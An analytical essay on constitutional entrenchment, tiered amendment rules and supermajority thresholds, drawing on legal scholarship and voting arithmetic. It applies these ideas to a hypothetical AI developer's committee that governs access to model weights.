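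The example developer could require the outside auditor's written consent to any change to Rule C, which lets the auditor read the log of access grants. The auditor would lose access to the log if the rule were repealed, and this requirement would stop four members who wanted to hide a grant from outvoting it. The six-vote requirement for Rule B instead lets a minority of the committee block a change. Both requirements can defeat a determined majority, which a delay or a drafting rule cannot do, but they can also block a good change.

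According to Perry, Barber thinks the kind of entrenchment in the United States Senate's filibuster rule does not fit the reasons for it. Ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 senators, so 41 can block a bill however long the Senate has discussed it. Senators often defend the rule as a way to protect debate, but that would justify a fixed period of discussion instead. The example developer would make the opposite mistake if it relied on a waiting period to stop four members who stood to gain from the change, because their reasons for wanting it would be just as strong a month later.

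### Undercutting

Perry points out that an institution can also depart from its default rules by making some changes easier. He calls this undercutting, and it too has three kinds.

Undercutting by form lets a legislature leave something unsaid. For example, under Britain's Interpretation Act 1978, a power to make bylaws normally includes a power to amend them, in case the legislature forgets to say so. Undercutting by time gives some proposals a faster process, for emergencies or for opportunities that will not last. Undercutting by reduced voting unit lets a proposal pass without somebody whose agreement the default rules require. Most British legislation once needed the agreement of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the monarch, but since the Parliament Act 1911, the Commons and the monarch have been able to pass most bills without the Lords.

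The 1911 Act kept the Lords' veto over bills to extend the life of a parliament beyond five years. A government could try to get around the veto by first deleting that exception under the Act's easier procedure and then postponing an election. In *Jackson v Attorney General* (2005), several judges said that the first step would be unlawful. They had to read this protection into the Act, which did not state it expressly.

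Undercutting matters for entrenchment because a protected rule is only as strong as the easiest lawful way round it. Suppose the example developer needs six votes to repeal Rule B, but an emergency clause lets any two members suspend any rule for 72 hours. The clause is sensible, because a hospital under cyberattack may need help immediately, but it lets anyone who can copy the weights within three days do so with two votes rather than six. To judge how well Rule B is protected, the developer would have to list every way to get the weights without a second approver and find the one that needs the fewest people. The list would include suspending the rule, redefining its terms and moving the weights to a subsidiary that the policy does not cover.

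The 1920 constitution of Austria's first republic required a referendum for a "total revision", but in 1934 the government replaced it with an authoritarian constitution by cabinet decree. According to Stelzer, the government avoided a referendum and instead invoked a 1917 law on wartime emergencies, which the drafters of 1920 had deliberately kept. That law almost certainly did not cover a new constitution, and Stelzer calls the event a coup, but the law let the government present it as legal.

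Informal conventions can undercut a rule without changing its text. In Canada a bill becomes law only with the Governor General's assent, but by convention the Governor General does not refuse. Under Britain's Salisbury Convention, the Lords are not supposed to hold up bills that carry out the government's election promises. Perry thinks conventional undercutting may be as common and important as the legal kind. At the example developer, the auditor's consent could become a formality, as royal assent has, and still look like a safeguard to anyone who read only the policy. If the company pays the auditor and the auditor has approved every change for five years, a refusal may come to seem rude.

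### Different procedures for different rules

A constitution can make most of its provisions fairly easy to amend and require a harder procedure for a small group. Dixon and Landau (2018), in *Tiered Constitutional Design*, argue that this is usually better than one amendment procedure of medium difficulty. A single threshold may be too high for routine corrections, such as changing how regions share tax revenue, and too low to stop a president from abolishing term limits.

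Section 74 of South Africa's constitution has three tiers. acts.co.za's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* gives the text of the upper two:

- Section 1, which lists founding values such as universal suffrage and the rule of law, needs 75% of the National Assembly and six of the nine provinces in the National Council of Provinces.
- Chapter 2, the Bill of Rights, needs two thirds of the Assembly and six provinces.
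- Any other provision needs two thirds of the Assembly, plus six provinces if the change affects the Council or provincial matters.

The 75% requirement is doubly entrenched because it also applies to the subsection that contains it. The subsection on the Bill of Rights falls under the last tier, so the Bill of Rights could be changed in two steps, first by amending that subsection to loosen its requirements and then by amending the Bill of Rights itself. A majority would gain little from doing this, because the first step would already take two thirds of the Assembly, and six provinces if it affected the Council's role.

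South Africa identifies its upper tiers mainly by listing provisions, while Austria uses a general description. Stelzer explains that most Austrian constitutional amendments need only a two-thirds vote in the lower house, with at least half the members present, but a "total revision" also needs a referendum. Austrian scholars and the Constitutional Court take this term to mean any severe alteration of a basic constitutional principle. The Court recognises three such principles: democracy, federalism and the *Rechtsstaat*, under which all state action must rest on law that courts can enforce. Austria's accession to the European Union is widely held to have needed a referendum as a total revision because it transferred legislative powers away from parliament.

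A general description can cover changes that the drafters did not foresee, but it is hard to apply to gradual ones. In the 1950s and 1960s parliament moved powers from Austria's nine states to the federation, a few at a time. Scholars warned of a "creeping total revision", but the idea never affected the Court's rulings, because no single amendment clearly went too far. The Court did intervene in 2001, after parliament passed a constitutional law declaring all the states' public procurement laws constitutional, which removed a whole field from the Court's review at once. Stelzer calls the ruling exceptional and adds that more careful drafting might have saved the law.

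The example developer would have the same difficulty if it required six votes for any change that "weakens" Rule B. Four members might exempt contractors in March, night shifts in May and small models in July, calling each change a clarification. One remedy is to compare each proposal with Rule B as the committee first adopted it, so that earlier exemptions count too. Somebody would still have to judge when the exemptions together weakened the rule.

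Drafters can also put the wrong changes on the upper tier. In California, voters can "amend" the state constitution by popular initiative, without the legislature, but a "revision" must first win a two-thirds vote in the legislature. The state's supreme court has tended to treat changes to the structure of government as revisions. In 2009 it upheld an initiative reversing the court's recognition of same-sex marriage because the change did not alter the structure of government enough. Dixon and Landau think the wrong changes face the stricter procedure, because initiatives are most useful for structural reforms that incumbents would block and most dangerous when a majority targets a minority's rights.

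They also warn against putting too much in the upper tier, because a constitution that protects everything heavily is rigid. They would reserve it for what competitive elections depend on, such as independent courts and limits on executive power. By similar reasoning, the example developer would leave Rule D, on customer tiers, under the default procedure and give more protection to the rules that stop insiders from taking access for themselves.

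By choosing a tier, an institution also declares what it values, perhaps insincerely. Albert (2013) notes in *Why Entrench Formal Amendment Rules?* that the Central African Republic and Chad made fundamental rights unamendable largely for public relations. To judge sincerity, he looks beyond the text to how political actors interpret the protected values and whether those values have spread through the political culture. A developer that advertises a six-vote rule should face the same scrutiny, and its log of access grants would be better evidence of its sincerity than the policy itself.

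### The case for binding later decision-makers

Entrenchment by votes lets people who agreed to a rule in the past defeat a majority that rejects it today. The best-known justification comes from Homer. Ulysses wanted to hear the sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. The social theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) to analyse precommitment, in which people restrict their own later choices. Applied to a constitution or an access policy, the argument runs roughly as follows:

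1. People in power will sometimes be tempted or frightened into choices that they would reject in a calmer moment.
2. They can predict which rules they will then want to break.
3. A constraint that they adopt in advance will still hold when that moment comes.
4. The constraint will prevent more harm than it causes by blocking good changes.
5. They therefore have reason to adopt it now, although it will later stop them from doing what they want.

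The first two premises are plausible for the example developer. A chief executive who voted for Rule B in January can foresee that he will resent it in the week before a launch, when one approver is on a plane and a competitor has just released a model.

The third is less secure, because nothing physically holds people to a constitution as the rope held Ulysses. In *Parchment and Politics* (2011), Daryl Levinson asks why powerful people would ever defer to rules that go against their interests. Hohnerlein, in *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments* (2024), suggests that they normally do so because they feel morally bound or because they expect others to comply. Software that releases the weights only when two people enter separate keys is closer to a rope, though its administrators can remove that requirement.

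The political theorist Stephen Holmes developed a different argument in *Passions and Constraint* (1995). He compared constitutional rules to the rules of grammar, which make speech possible rather than restricting it. An assembly that had to decide how to vote before every vote would never get to the issue itself, so inheriting a procedure gives it the power to make policy. This is a good reason to have settled procedures, but a weaker reason to make them very hard to change, since an assembly gets most of the benefit as long as its members don't keep reopening the question.

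### Jefferson, Waldron and the cost of mistakes

Thomas Jefferson argued in a September 1789 letter to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living and that one generation may not bind another. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time. He did not think a power of repeal was enough, because factions and corrupt representatives could stop a majority from using it.

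Madison replied that regular expiry would bring periods of dangerous uncertainty. He added that the living inherit benefits from the dead as well as burdens, and that people who leave a law in place can be taken to accept it. But leaving a law in place is weaker evidence of acceptance when the law is harder to amend. Dixon and Landau observe that where change is legally impossible, nobody can tell whether a rule survives because people support it or because they cannot remove it.

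Expiry would also make Rule B easier to remove at the example developer. Suppose the rule lapsed every two years unless four members voted to renew it. Repeal takes six votes, but four opponents could end the rule by voting against renewal. If renewal needed six votes, two opponents would be enough. A compulsory review every two years, with Rule B staying in force unless six members voted to change it, would let newcomers be heard without this risk.

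The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron made a deeper objection in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Ulysses bound himself, knowing that the Sirens' song would impair his judgement, whereas a majority that entrenches a rule binds other people, including the minority who opposed it. Those who later want to change the rule may have reached a different answer through careful thought, not madness or fear, in which case entrenchment gives one side of a reasonable disagreement a lasting advantage.

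Waldron illustrated this with a woman who settles on one form of religious faith, locks away her theology books and gives a friend the key, telling him never to return it. Months later she has doubts and asks for the key. If the friend refuses, he sides with her earlier opinion against her present one. This differs from keeping car keys she gave him before a party, which would protect her from weakness of will. Elster later came to doubt the comparison with Ulysses, and in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he accepted that constitution-makers usually bind others rather than themselves.

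Hohnerlein agrees that broad support at the founding cannot justify entrenching whatever the founders liked. He thinks the justification must come from the content of the rule. He finds it easier to defend entrenching the democratic process and rights that ensure respect for individuals than entrenching economic policy or cultural traditions, because that process and those rights help make majority decisions acceptable to everyone. This answers part of Waldron's objection, although people also disagree about which rights to entrench.

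Waldron's objection is weaker when applied to the example developer. He was defending the equal right of citizens to settle their disagreements by voting, and seven people on a corporate committee have no comparable right to decide, with four votes, who may use a dangerous model. A vote to suspend Rule A is also not an honest disagreement about policy if the people voting will receive the access. But members who disagree about Rule D probably do have different views of what customers need, and the earlier majority has no special claim to be right.

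The objection also applies mainly to voting thresholds, since a required delay or written explanation still lets the same majority win. Elster's later work moved towards such devices. According to Barber's review of *Securities Against Misrule*, Elster follows Jeremy Bentham in trying to remove obstacles to good decisions rather than design rules to produce particular outcomes.

Even justified entrenchment can preserve a mistake. Gilbert (2017), in *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse*, argues that entrenchment limits both the number and the size of the changes that pass. Suppose a grant of access to a model without safeguards lasts 90 days, and all seven committee members think that is too long. Four want 20 days, while the other three would rather keep 90 than go below 60. The committee could cut the period to 20 days if a change required four votes, but only to 60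 if it required six.

The usual reply is to entrench less, by keeping the upper tier small. For an access policy, another option is to make only loosening difficult, because a committee that wrongly refuses to share weights can share them next month, but no later vote can retrieve copies it wrongly shared. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, show that political actors entrench their policies by many means besides formal rules, and an irreversible release would entrench the decision to share without any rule. Premise 4 is therefore most plausible for rules that prevent irreversible steps, and weaker for rules whose failures the company could notice and correct.

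### Detailed rules that change often

Versteeg and Zackin (2016), in *Constitutions Unentrenched*, question whether entrenchment is the purpose of most constitutions. Using data on democratic national constitutions and those of American states, they find that most are revised often and so cannot fix much in place. They argue that frequent revision, which theorists might call a failure of design, is part of a different method of control. Drafters wrote highly specific texts, to leave less discretion to the people who interpret and carry them out, and updated those texts as circumstances changed.

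An official can escape a rule by changing its words or by reading them loosely. Rigidity makes the words harder to change, but it can make loose reading worse, because a text that nobody can update becomes vaguer in its application every year. Specific wording makes loose reading harder. If the example developer's Rule B required "appropriate review", an approver could call a two-line email appropriate. A detailed version might require both approvers to record their reasons before access opens, limit each grant to 14 days and name fine-tuned copies of the model. It would need frequent revision, since a list of covered models can go out of date within weeks.

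Detailed constitutional rules restrain those in power only if someone else writes the amendments. In the 1980s Austria's Constitutional Court began striking down laws that let a new business open only if it could show that the market needed it. In some cases parliament responded by re-enacting the tests as constitutional law, which the Court could no longer strike down in the ordinary way. These amendments were specific and prompt, and they limited the discretion of the judges who interpreted the constitution, but they also freed parliament from a check on its own laws.

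At the example developer, detailed rules would constrain the approvers and the administrators of the permission system, who apply the policy but cannot amend it. They would do little to constrain the committee, which could add an equally detailed exemption for the chief executive. Dixon and Landau note that tiered constitutions often pair detailed language with easy amendment and abstract language with strong protection. The developer could likewise make the rules on covered models and the length of a grant detailed and easy to amend. The requirement for two independent approvers would need both detailed language and strong protection, because the approvers could exploit vague wording and the committee could exploit easy amendment.

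## Supermajority requirements: arithmetic and evidence

If the example developer decides to protect Rule B by requiring a supermajority, it still has to choose how large. Thresholds of five, six and seven votes out of seven block very different shares of proposed changes. How much those shares differ depends partly on whether the members decide independently.

### What a threshold does

If a change needs k votes on a committee of n members, opponents can block it when fewer than k members are left to support it. The blocking minority is therefore n − k + 1. On the seven-member committee, that is four members when a change needs four votes, three when it needs five, two when it needs six and one when it needs all seven.

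The rule has to specify whether the threshold counts all members or only those present. The political scientist George Tsebelis notes in *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* (2025) that Germany requires two thirds of all the members of each chamber. If the developer required "two thirds of the members present" and allowed the committee to meet with only four members, three votes could repeal Rule B, fewer than the committee needs for an ordinary change.

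A simple model shows how much protection each threshold gives. Assume that the members vote independently, so that one member's vote gives no clue to another's, and that each approves a proposal with probability p. The chance that it passes is given by the binomial formula:

P(pass) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed over j from k to n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j supporters from n members. Suppose each of the seven members has a 0.3 probability of approving a harmful change, such as letting one approver release the weights alone. At a threshold of six, the change passes if six or seven members approve, which has a probability of 7 × 0.3^6 × 0.7 + 0.3^7, or about 0.4%. The table repeats the calculation for the other thresholds, and for a good change that each member approves with probability 0.8. Its last column covers a case in which the chief executive controls three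 votes.

| Votes needed | Blocking minority | Harmful change passes | Good change passes | Harmful change passes with three controlled votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 12.6% | 96.7% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 3 | 2.9% | 85.2% | 34.8% |
| 6 | 2 | 0.4% | 57.7% | 8.4% |
| 7 | 1 | 0.02% | 21.0% | 0.8% |

A higher threshold makes the committee less likely to pass a harmful change and more likely to block a good one. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed a similar trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), an economic study of voting rules. They defined external costs as the losses a member suffers when others in the group decide against him. These losses shrink as the group requires more agreement, and under unanimity he can veto anything that would hurt him. Decision costs are the time and bargaining needed to reach agreement. They rise as more people have to agree, and rise steeply near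 unanimity because each remaining holdout can demand something in return for his vote. Buchanan and Tullock concluded that a group should pick the threshold that minimises the sum of the two costs, and they saw no reason why that should always be a simple majority.

The binomial figures leave out bargaining, but they can be used to compare the two errors. If harmful and good proposals are equally common, going from four votes to five stops 9.7 more of every 100 harmful changes and 11.5 more of every 100 good ones. Requiring the fifth vote is worthwhile if passing a harmful change is at least 1.2 times as bad as losing a good one. Going from five to six stops only 2.5 more harmful changes per 100 but 27.5 more good ones, so passing a harmful change would have to be at least 11 times as bad. The loss of a model's weights could easily be that bad, though a badly designed subscription tier could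 not.

### Votes that somebody controls

Now suppose that three committee members owe their jobs to the chief executive, who has no seat himself, and always vote as he wishes. If he wants the harmful change, it starts with three votes and needs k − 3 more from the other four members. With a threshold of four, one more vote is enough, and the chance that at least one of the four approves is 1 − 0.7^4, or 76.0%. With a threshold of five the change passes 34.8% of the time, and with six, 8.4%. A threshold of six still gives the best protection of the three, but the harmful change is about 22 times as likely to pass under it as when everyone voted independently.

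The case for requiring six votes instead of five also becomes much stronger, because the sixth vote now stops 26.5 more of every 100 harmful changes, rather than 2.5. A developer that suspects some of its members of voting under instruction therefore has reason to require six votes, a threshold that would otherwise block too many good changes.

In general, if someone controls c votes, the same formula applies to the other n − c members, who have to supply k − c votes. If k is no larger than c, the change passes however they vote, so the threshold gives no protection. If the chief executive took a seat himself, alongside his three loyal members, he would control four votes. The harmful change would then pass every time at a threshold of four, 65.7% of the time at five and 21.6% at six.

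A two-thirds rule for constitutional amendments restrains a governing party only while that party holds less than two thirds of the seats in parliament. Tsebelis points out that a party with the required majority can amend the constitution at will, as Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party could before 1994. Hungary's governing party could do the same after it won two thirds of the seats in 2010.

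Controlled votes can also block changes. Anyone who controls n − k + 1 votes has a veto, so at a threshold of five the chief executive's three members could defeat every attempt to tighten Rule B. At six, two members would be enough. This is another reason to require a supermajority only for loosening the rule and to let four votes tighten it.

### Members who make the same mistake

Even members who take no instructions can make the same mistake, because they work for the same company, read the same briefing before a vote and may all hear that a competitor is about to release a better model. Their errors are then not independent, and the threshold prevents far fewer mistakes than the table suggests.

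Suppose the security team writes the briefing and badly understates a risk one time in five. Each member approves the harmful change with probability 0.9 after a misleading briefing and 0.15 after an accurate one. On average, each member still approves 30% of the time, but the change now passes 20.9% of the time with a threshold of four votes, 19.6% with five and 17.0% with six. Raising the threshold hardly helps because the harmful change rarely passes without a misleading briefing, and after one, six or more members usually approve. If all seven members always voted alike, the change would pass 30% of the time at any threshold.

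A committee with this problem would gain more from a second source of information than from a higher threshold. It could give one seat to someone who does not rely on the security team's briefing, or require an outside auditor's consent, which in Barber's terms is entrenchment by expanded voting unit. The auditor's consent helps only if she investigates for herself, because she is likely to make the same mistake if she reads the same briefing.

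### The objection that supermajorities favour the status quo

In *Counting the Many*, the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg argues that supermajority rules are a poor remedy for the faults of majority rule. She writes that these rules began as a way to relax the requirement of unanimity. Medieval electors of the pope were supposed to agree unanimously, and a supermajority rule let them decide even when a few held out. Constitution-makers later adopted supermajority rules to restrain majorities.

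Two of her cases show how a supermajority requirement can defeat widely supported changes. Congress approved the Equal Rights Amendment in 1972 by well over the two-thirds majority it needed, and 35 of the required 38 states ratified it. It failed when the deadline passed in June 1982, though seven more votes in the senates of Nevada, North Carolina and Florida would have been enough. In British Columbia, a citizens' assembly of about 160 people spent much of 2004 studying electoral systems and proposed a new one. The proposal won 57.7% of the vote in the 2005 referendum and a majority in 77 of 79 districts, but the government had set the threshold at 60%.

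Schwartzberg objects to supermajority rules partly because they weigh citizens' judgments unequally, and she thinks a democracy should presume that those judgments have equal merit. If a change needs five votes of seven, three opponents defeat four supporters. She also denies that such rules reliably protect the weak, because they give a veto to any large enough minority. American senators, for example, used the filibuster against civil rights bills. At the example developer, the two members who can block a change under a six-vote rule might be the ones who care most about security or the chief executive's friends.

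Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* answers the equality argument with a theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952. May showed that only majority rule satisfies four conditions at once, including anonymity (treating every voter identically) and neutrality (treating both outcomes identically). A supermajority rule satisfies anonymity, because the result would stay the same if two members swapped votes, but it fails neutrality, because a vote against change counts for more than a vote for it. No member therefore has more voting power than another. This reply is correct but incomplete, because some people can predict which side they will be on. A member whose job is to ship products quickly, for example, will usually be the one asking for looser rules.

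Schwartzberg herself accepts the bias in a few settings, such as juries, where there may be a moral reason to favour one outcome. A vote to loosen Rule B is more like a jury's decision than a referendum, because one of the two possible errors is irreversible.

Melissa Schwartzberg would replace supermajorities with "complex-majoritarian" procedures, which slow a decision down and improve deliberation but let a majority win in the end. In *Melissa Schwartzberg's Counting the Many*, a review of her book, the legal scholar Eric Posner gives the example of an amendment that needs two majority votes separated by time, and then ratification. He objects that this also favours the status quo.

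A procedure can favour the status quo, as he says, and still make fewer mistakes than a supermajority. Suppose the example developer required two votes a month apart, each with a threshold of four, and members reconsidered the matter afresh each time. The harmful change would pass both votes 1.6% of the time and the good change 93.4% of the time. A single vote with a threshold of five does worse on both counts, at 2.9% and 85.2%. The assumption that members reconsider afresh is generous, since most people vote as they did the month before. The advantage also disappears if three members vote under instruction, because the harmful change then passes both votes about 58% of the time, compared with 34.8% under the five-vote rule. Repeated majority votes are therefore better than a supermajority at preventing honest mistakes, but worse when some votes are controlled.

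### Do demanding rules reduce amendment?

All these percentages depend on probabilities chosen for illustration. Political scientists have studied since the 1990s whether countries with demanding amendment rules amend their constitutions less often, and they still disagree.

Lutz (1994), in *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment*, examined every amendment to the constitutions of the 50 American states since 1776, then checked the patterns against 32 national constitutions. He closely estimated amendment rates with an equation that used a constitution's length and the difficulty of its amendment procedure. His index of difficulty placed New Zealand's constitution among the easiest to amend, because a simple majority in its single chamber is enough, and the American one among the hardest. It rated Japan's constitution as easier to amend than the American one, although Japan's has not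 been amended since it took effect in 1947.

Later researchers built rival indices. Some counted the bodies that must agree, others measured the size of the majority required, and others added delays or referendums. Astrid Lorenz compared 39 constitutions and ranked Belgium's as the most rigid. Pew Research Center's *Hardest and easiest national constitutions to amend* applied Lutz's scoring to the easiest amendment route in each of 106 democracies. When Tom Ginsburg and James Melton compared the main academic indices, they found that only three pairs had a correlation above 0.5 and one pair had a negative correlation, so the indices can't all be good measures of the same thing.

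Ginsburg and Melton later questioned the whole approach in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015). They suggested that each country has an "amendment culture", a set of shared attitudes about whether amending the constitution is desirable, whatever the issue. No cross-national measure of these attitudes existed, so they used the amendment rate under the country's previous constitution. With data on 790 past and present constitutions, they tested whether amendments depended on amendment culture, the voting threshold, the number of bodies that propose and approve changes, a requirement for votes in several sessions, judicial review, and the constitution's length and age.

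The past amendment rate predicted amendments better than the formal rules did. None of the institutional variables was statistically significant, and only the number of approving bodies had the expected sign. Higher voting thresholds were associated with more amendments.

The British case suggests why formal rules might matter so little. Contiades and Fotiadou, in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (2016), note that Britain has no entrenched constitutional text, yet its politicians restrain themselves in constitutional matters. They also describe a Greek rule that does not work as intended. Greece requires a general election between two parliamentary votes on an amendment so that the people can have a say, but voters choose a party for its general programme, and the amendment normally plays no part in the campaign.

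### Albert's doubts about measuring difficulty

Richard Albert thinks no ranking of amendment difficulty is reliable. In *Measuring Amendment Difficulty*, a chapter of his 2019 book on constitutional amendments, he argues that rankings leave out everything the constitution's text does not mention, such as public reverence for the constitution, unwritten changes to the amendment procedure and the habits of politicians. He distinguishes between cultures that speed up formal amendment, those that prevent it, and those that redirect change to other channels, such as court rulings.

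Article V has required the same supermajorities since 1789, so an index based on its text gives 1915 and 2022 the same score. But the pace of amendment has varied widely. In *Constitutional Amendments from Design to Culture*, Delaney (2020) counts four amendments between 1909 and 1919 and another four between 1960 and 1971. Albert writes in *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* (2022) that the first burst led members of Congress to propose making amendment harder. He now considers the constitution practically unamendable. Of roughly 12,000 proposals since the founding, 27 have succeeded.

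Albert also cites the legal scholar Rosalind Dixon on the growing number of states. Three quarters of the states meant 10 out of 13 at the founding and means 38 out of 50 now. Dixon estimates that this growth has made ratification harder, and that a threshold of about 62%, or 31 states, would now be equivalent to the original one. Under the binomial formula, the effect depends on how likely each state is to ratify. If each state ratifies independently with probability 0.7, the move from 13 states to 50 cuts the chance of success from 42% to 22%. If the probability is 0.8, the chance rises from 75% to 81%, because a larger group's vote is more likely to be close to its average. Similarly, if a company enlarges its committee and keeps the required fraction fixed, changes with very wide support become easier to pass, and changes with slightly less support become harder.

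### Tsebelis's defence of rules

Tsebelis argues that amendment rules matter as limits on change, not as causes of it. If the seven committee members are ranked from the strictest on access to the most permissive, and a change needs five votes, no five members will agree to move a policy that lies between the third member's preferred position and the fifth's. If a change needs six votes, this range stretches from the second member's position to the sixth's. Tsebelis calls this range the core.

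Suppose the three most permissive members now become far more permissive, the third-strictest becomes slightly more so, and the two strictest don't move. With a five-vote threshold, the policy can loosen only slightly, as far as the third-strictest member will accept. With a six-vote threshold, it can't loosen at all, because the second-strictest member has to agree and she hasn't moved.

A demanding rule therefore guarantees few amendments unless the members largely agree. A lax rule permits many amendments but doesn't cause them, since the members may be content with the status quo. Tsebelis infers that countries with lax rules should amend more on average and that their amendment rates should also vary more. Earlier studies looked only at the average.

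He tested this in *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate* (2025) on the 103 countries that met his definition of a democracy in 2013. His index of rigidity adds up the voting thresholds in the elected bodies that must approve an amendment. For example, Greece scores 1.10 because one parliament must approve by three fifths and the next by a simple majority. Small adjustments cover quorums, delays and alternative routes. Scores range from 0.5 to 1.85 and average 0.89. He also asked country experts to rate the importance of each amendment, and his team rated the amendments of countries where no expert replied.

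On average, these countries amended their constitutions about once every four years. His estimates imply that a country whose rigidity is one standard deviation above average amends about once every six years. If rigidity had no effect on the average or the spread, a pattern this strong would appear by chance in about two of every thousand samples. The statistical evidence for the whole pattern was stronger for the more important amendments, mostly because the spread narrowed sharply as rigidity rose.

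These results are good evidence against the claim that rules never matter, but they are less solid than Tsebelis suggests. When he restricted the sample to the 72 countries with higher democracy scores, the average rate of fundamental amendments no longer fell reliably as rigidity increased. The narrowing of the spread held up well, but part of it may occur only because amendment rates can't go below zero, so they are bound to bunch together where fundamental amendments are rare.

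Tsebelis responds to Ginsburg and Melton in *Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments* (2025). He found that most democracies that replaced their constitutions kept equally rigid amendment rules, so a steady amendment rate might reflect steady rules rather than a steady culture. Ginsburg and Melton included the rules in their analysis, which should have separated the effects of rules and culture, but only if they measured the rules well. The poor agreement among the indices gives some reason to doubt that.

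His statistical argument is that including the past amendment rate in the analysis can hide the effect of the rules. He simulated data in which three rules had known effects of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3 and the past rate had an effect of 0.8, then analysed the data as Ginsburg and Melton had analysed theirs. With 100 cases, the estimated effects were −0.58, 0.10 and −0.01 for the rules and 0.98 for the past rate. Someone who saw only these estimates would conclude that culture, rather than the rules, mattered.

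Tsebelis's simulation shows that Ginsburg and Melton's method can exaggerate the effect of culture and miss the effect of rules, but not that culture has no effect. The past amendment rate had a large real effect in the simulated world because Tsebelis built one in. The margins of error on the three rules were also wide enough to include the true values, so much of the problem was a shortage of data, and Ginsburg and Melton had far more constitutions than the simulation's 100.

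In reply to Albert, Tsebelis treats unwritten influences as random noise. He simulated countries where informal practices varied two and a half times as much as formal rigidity, and each unit of rigidity had a true effect of −0.6 on amendments. His estimate was −1.55 with ten countries and −0.62 with a hundred. Albert's unwritten influences would then cancel out in a large comparison, but only if they were unrelated to the written rules, which is doubtful. Britain, for example, may have managed without entrenchment because its politicians were already restrained.

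*What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?* (Tarabar and Young, 2019) measured culture directly, using survey-based indices to study up to 128 constitutional episodes in 54 countries. Tsebelis reports that individualism and discomfort with uncertainty predicted amendment rates in that study, and that the past amendment rate was no longer significant once these two measures were included. He finds the causal chain too long to be convincing. He argues that if individualism shaped constitutions, it should also lower income taxes, but in the 28 democracies he checked, the more individualist countries collected more income tax.

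### A committee with no history

The example developer can't use Ginsburg and Melton's predictor, because its access policy has no predecessor. The measure is also unreliable for young institutions. The first American constitution, the Articles of Confederation, was never amended, so by their measure the United States began in 1789 with no culture of amendment, yet it adopted ten amendments by the end of 1791. The developer could look instead at how its managers have treated other inconvenient rules, such as spending limits or security reviews, but nobody has tested whether that predicts anything.

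The developer has only one committee, and Tsebelis's results can't be used to predict what it will do. In his simulated sample of a hundred countries, formal rigidity had a real effect but accounted for only about 6% of the variation in amendments. An average across many countries can be informative even when the rule is little help in predicting amendments in any one of them.

His theory is more useful here than his averages because it shows which facts the developer needs: how many members the chief executive can appoint, dismiss or promote, and how far the remaining members' views differ from the chief executive's. If the chief executive can count on three votes, a five-vote threshold stops him only if no more than one of the other four members supports him. A six-vote threshold stops him even if two do. The developer can check who appoints whom before it adopts the rule, but it can only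 guess at its future culture.

The rules may also help to form that culture. *Social capital institutional rules and constitutional amendment rates* notes that scholars who focus on institutions have argued that a country's constitutional culture may result from its institutions. Delaney asks how far drafters can shape it on purpose. In a new company, the first few votes are likely to matter a great deal, because members will learn from them whether the threshold is negotiable.

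The developer will also find it hard to tell from its own records whether the threshold works. Schwartzberg told the CMC Forum, a student publication, that proposals likely to fail under a supermajority rule never come to a vote. If two years pass without a motion to repeal Rule B, the six-vote requirement may have deterred four members who wanted repeal, or no member may have wanted it. Minutes that record withdrawn and informally suggested motions, and how many members supported each, would help distinguish these cases.

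## Unamendable clauses and courts that strike down amendments

A six-vote requirement protects Rule B only while nobody controls six votes. Some constitutions contain rules that no majority can change. The example developer could do the same with a sentence such as "The committee may not repeal or suspend Rule A." Even a unanimous vote to suspend Rule A would then have no legal effect.

That sentence would be an express limit on amendment, because it is written in the constitution. Courts have also found implied limits in constitutions whose wording seems to allow any amendment that follows the procedure. A court that enforces either kind of limit applies the unconstitutional amendment doctrine, under which an amendment can be void because of its content even if it followed the correct procedure. The doctrine sounds contradictory because an amendment becomes part of the constitution, and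 a later rule normally displaces an earlier one of the same rank.

Courts do not enforce every express limit on amendment. France first made its republican form of government unamendable in 1884, and its present constitution also forbids amending it, but the Constitutional Council held in 2003 that it had no power to review amendments.

### Germany's eternity clause

The best-known unamendable clause is Article 79(3) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949. Its drafters had lived under the Weimar constitution, which most lawyers of the time read as letting a two-thirds majority change anything. Schmidt-Holtmann, in *D3 Fall 8 Ewigkeitsklausel*, a university teaching note, gives the German wording. It rules out any amendment that affects:

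- the division of the federation into states, called Länder
- the participation of the Länder, in principle, in making federal law
- the principles laid down in Articles 1 and 20

Article 1 protects human dignity and binds the state to respect basic rights. Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state whose authorities must obey the law. The articles between them, which contain most of the individual rights, are not on the list of unamendable provisions. Parliament may therefore narrow the right to free speech by amendment, as long as it leaves dignity and democracy intact.

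Article 79(3) doesn't list itself either, but German lawyers reject the two-step change of deleting the clause and then abolishing what it protected. A paper by the research service of the Bundestag, Germany's lower house, explains that amendments can neither abolish nor weaken the clause, because it can serve as a standard for judging amendments only if it ranks above the rest of the Basic Law. The paper adds that the list is closed, so parliament can't lengthen it by amendment.

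The German people could still adopt a different constitution, as the Basic Law's final article mentions. In its 2009 ruling on the European Union's Lisbon Treaty, the Federal Constitutional Court held that no legislative, executive or judicial body may give up the essential elements of the constitution, because that power belongs to the people.

The court has never struck down an amendment under Article 79(3). It came closest in 1970, over an amendment that let the authorities intercept letters and telephone calls without ever telling the person concerned, and that replaced court review with review by a body that parliament appointed. Five judges upheld the amendment and three dissented. The majority thought the clause forbids abandoning a principle but allows parliament to modify how it applies for good reasons. The example developer could face the same argument if its committee replaced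 the outside auditor in Rule C with an internal panel, because someone would still review the log.

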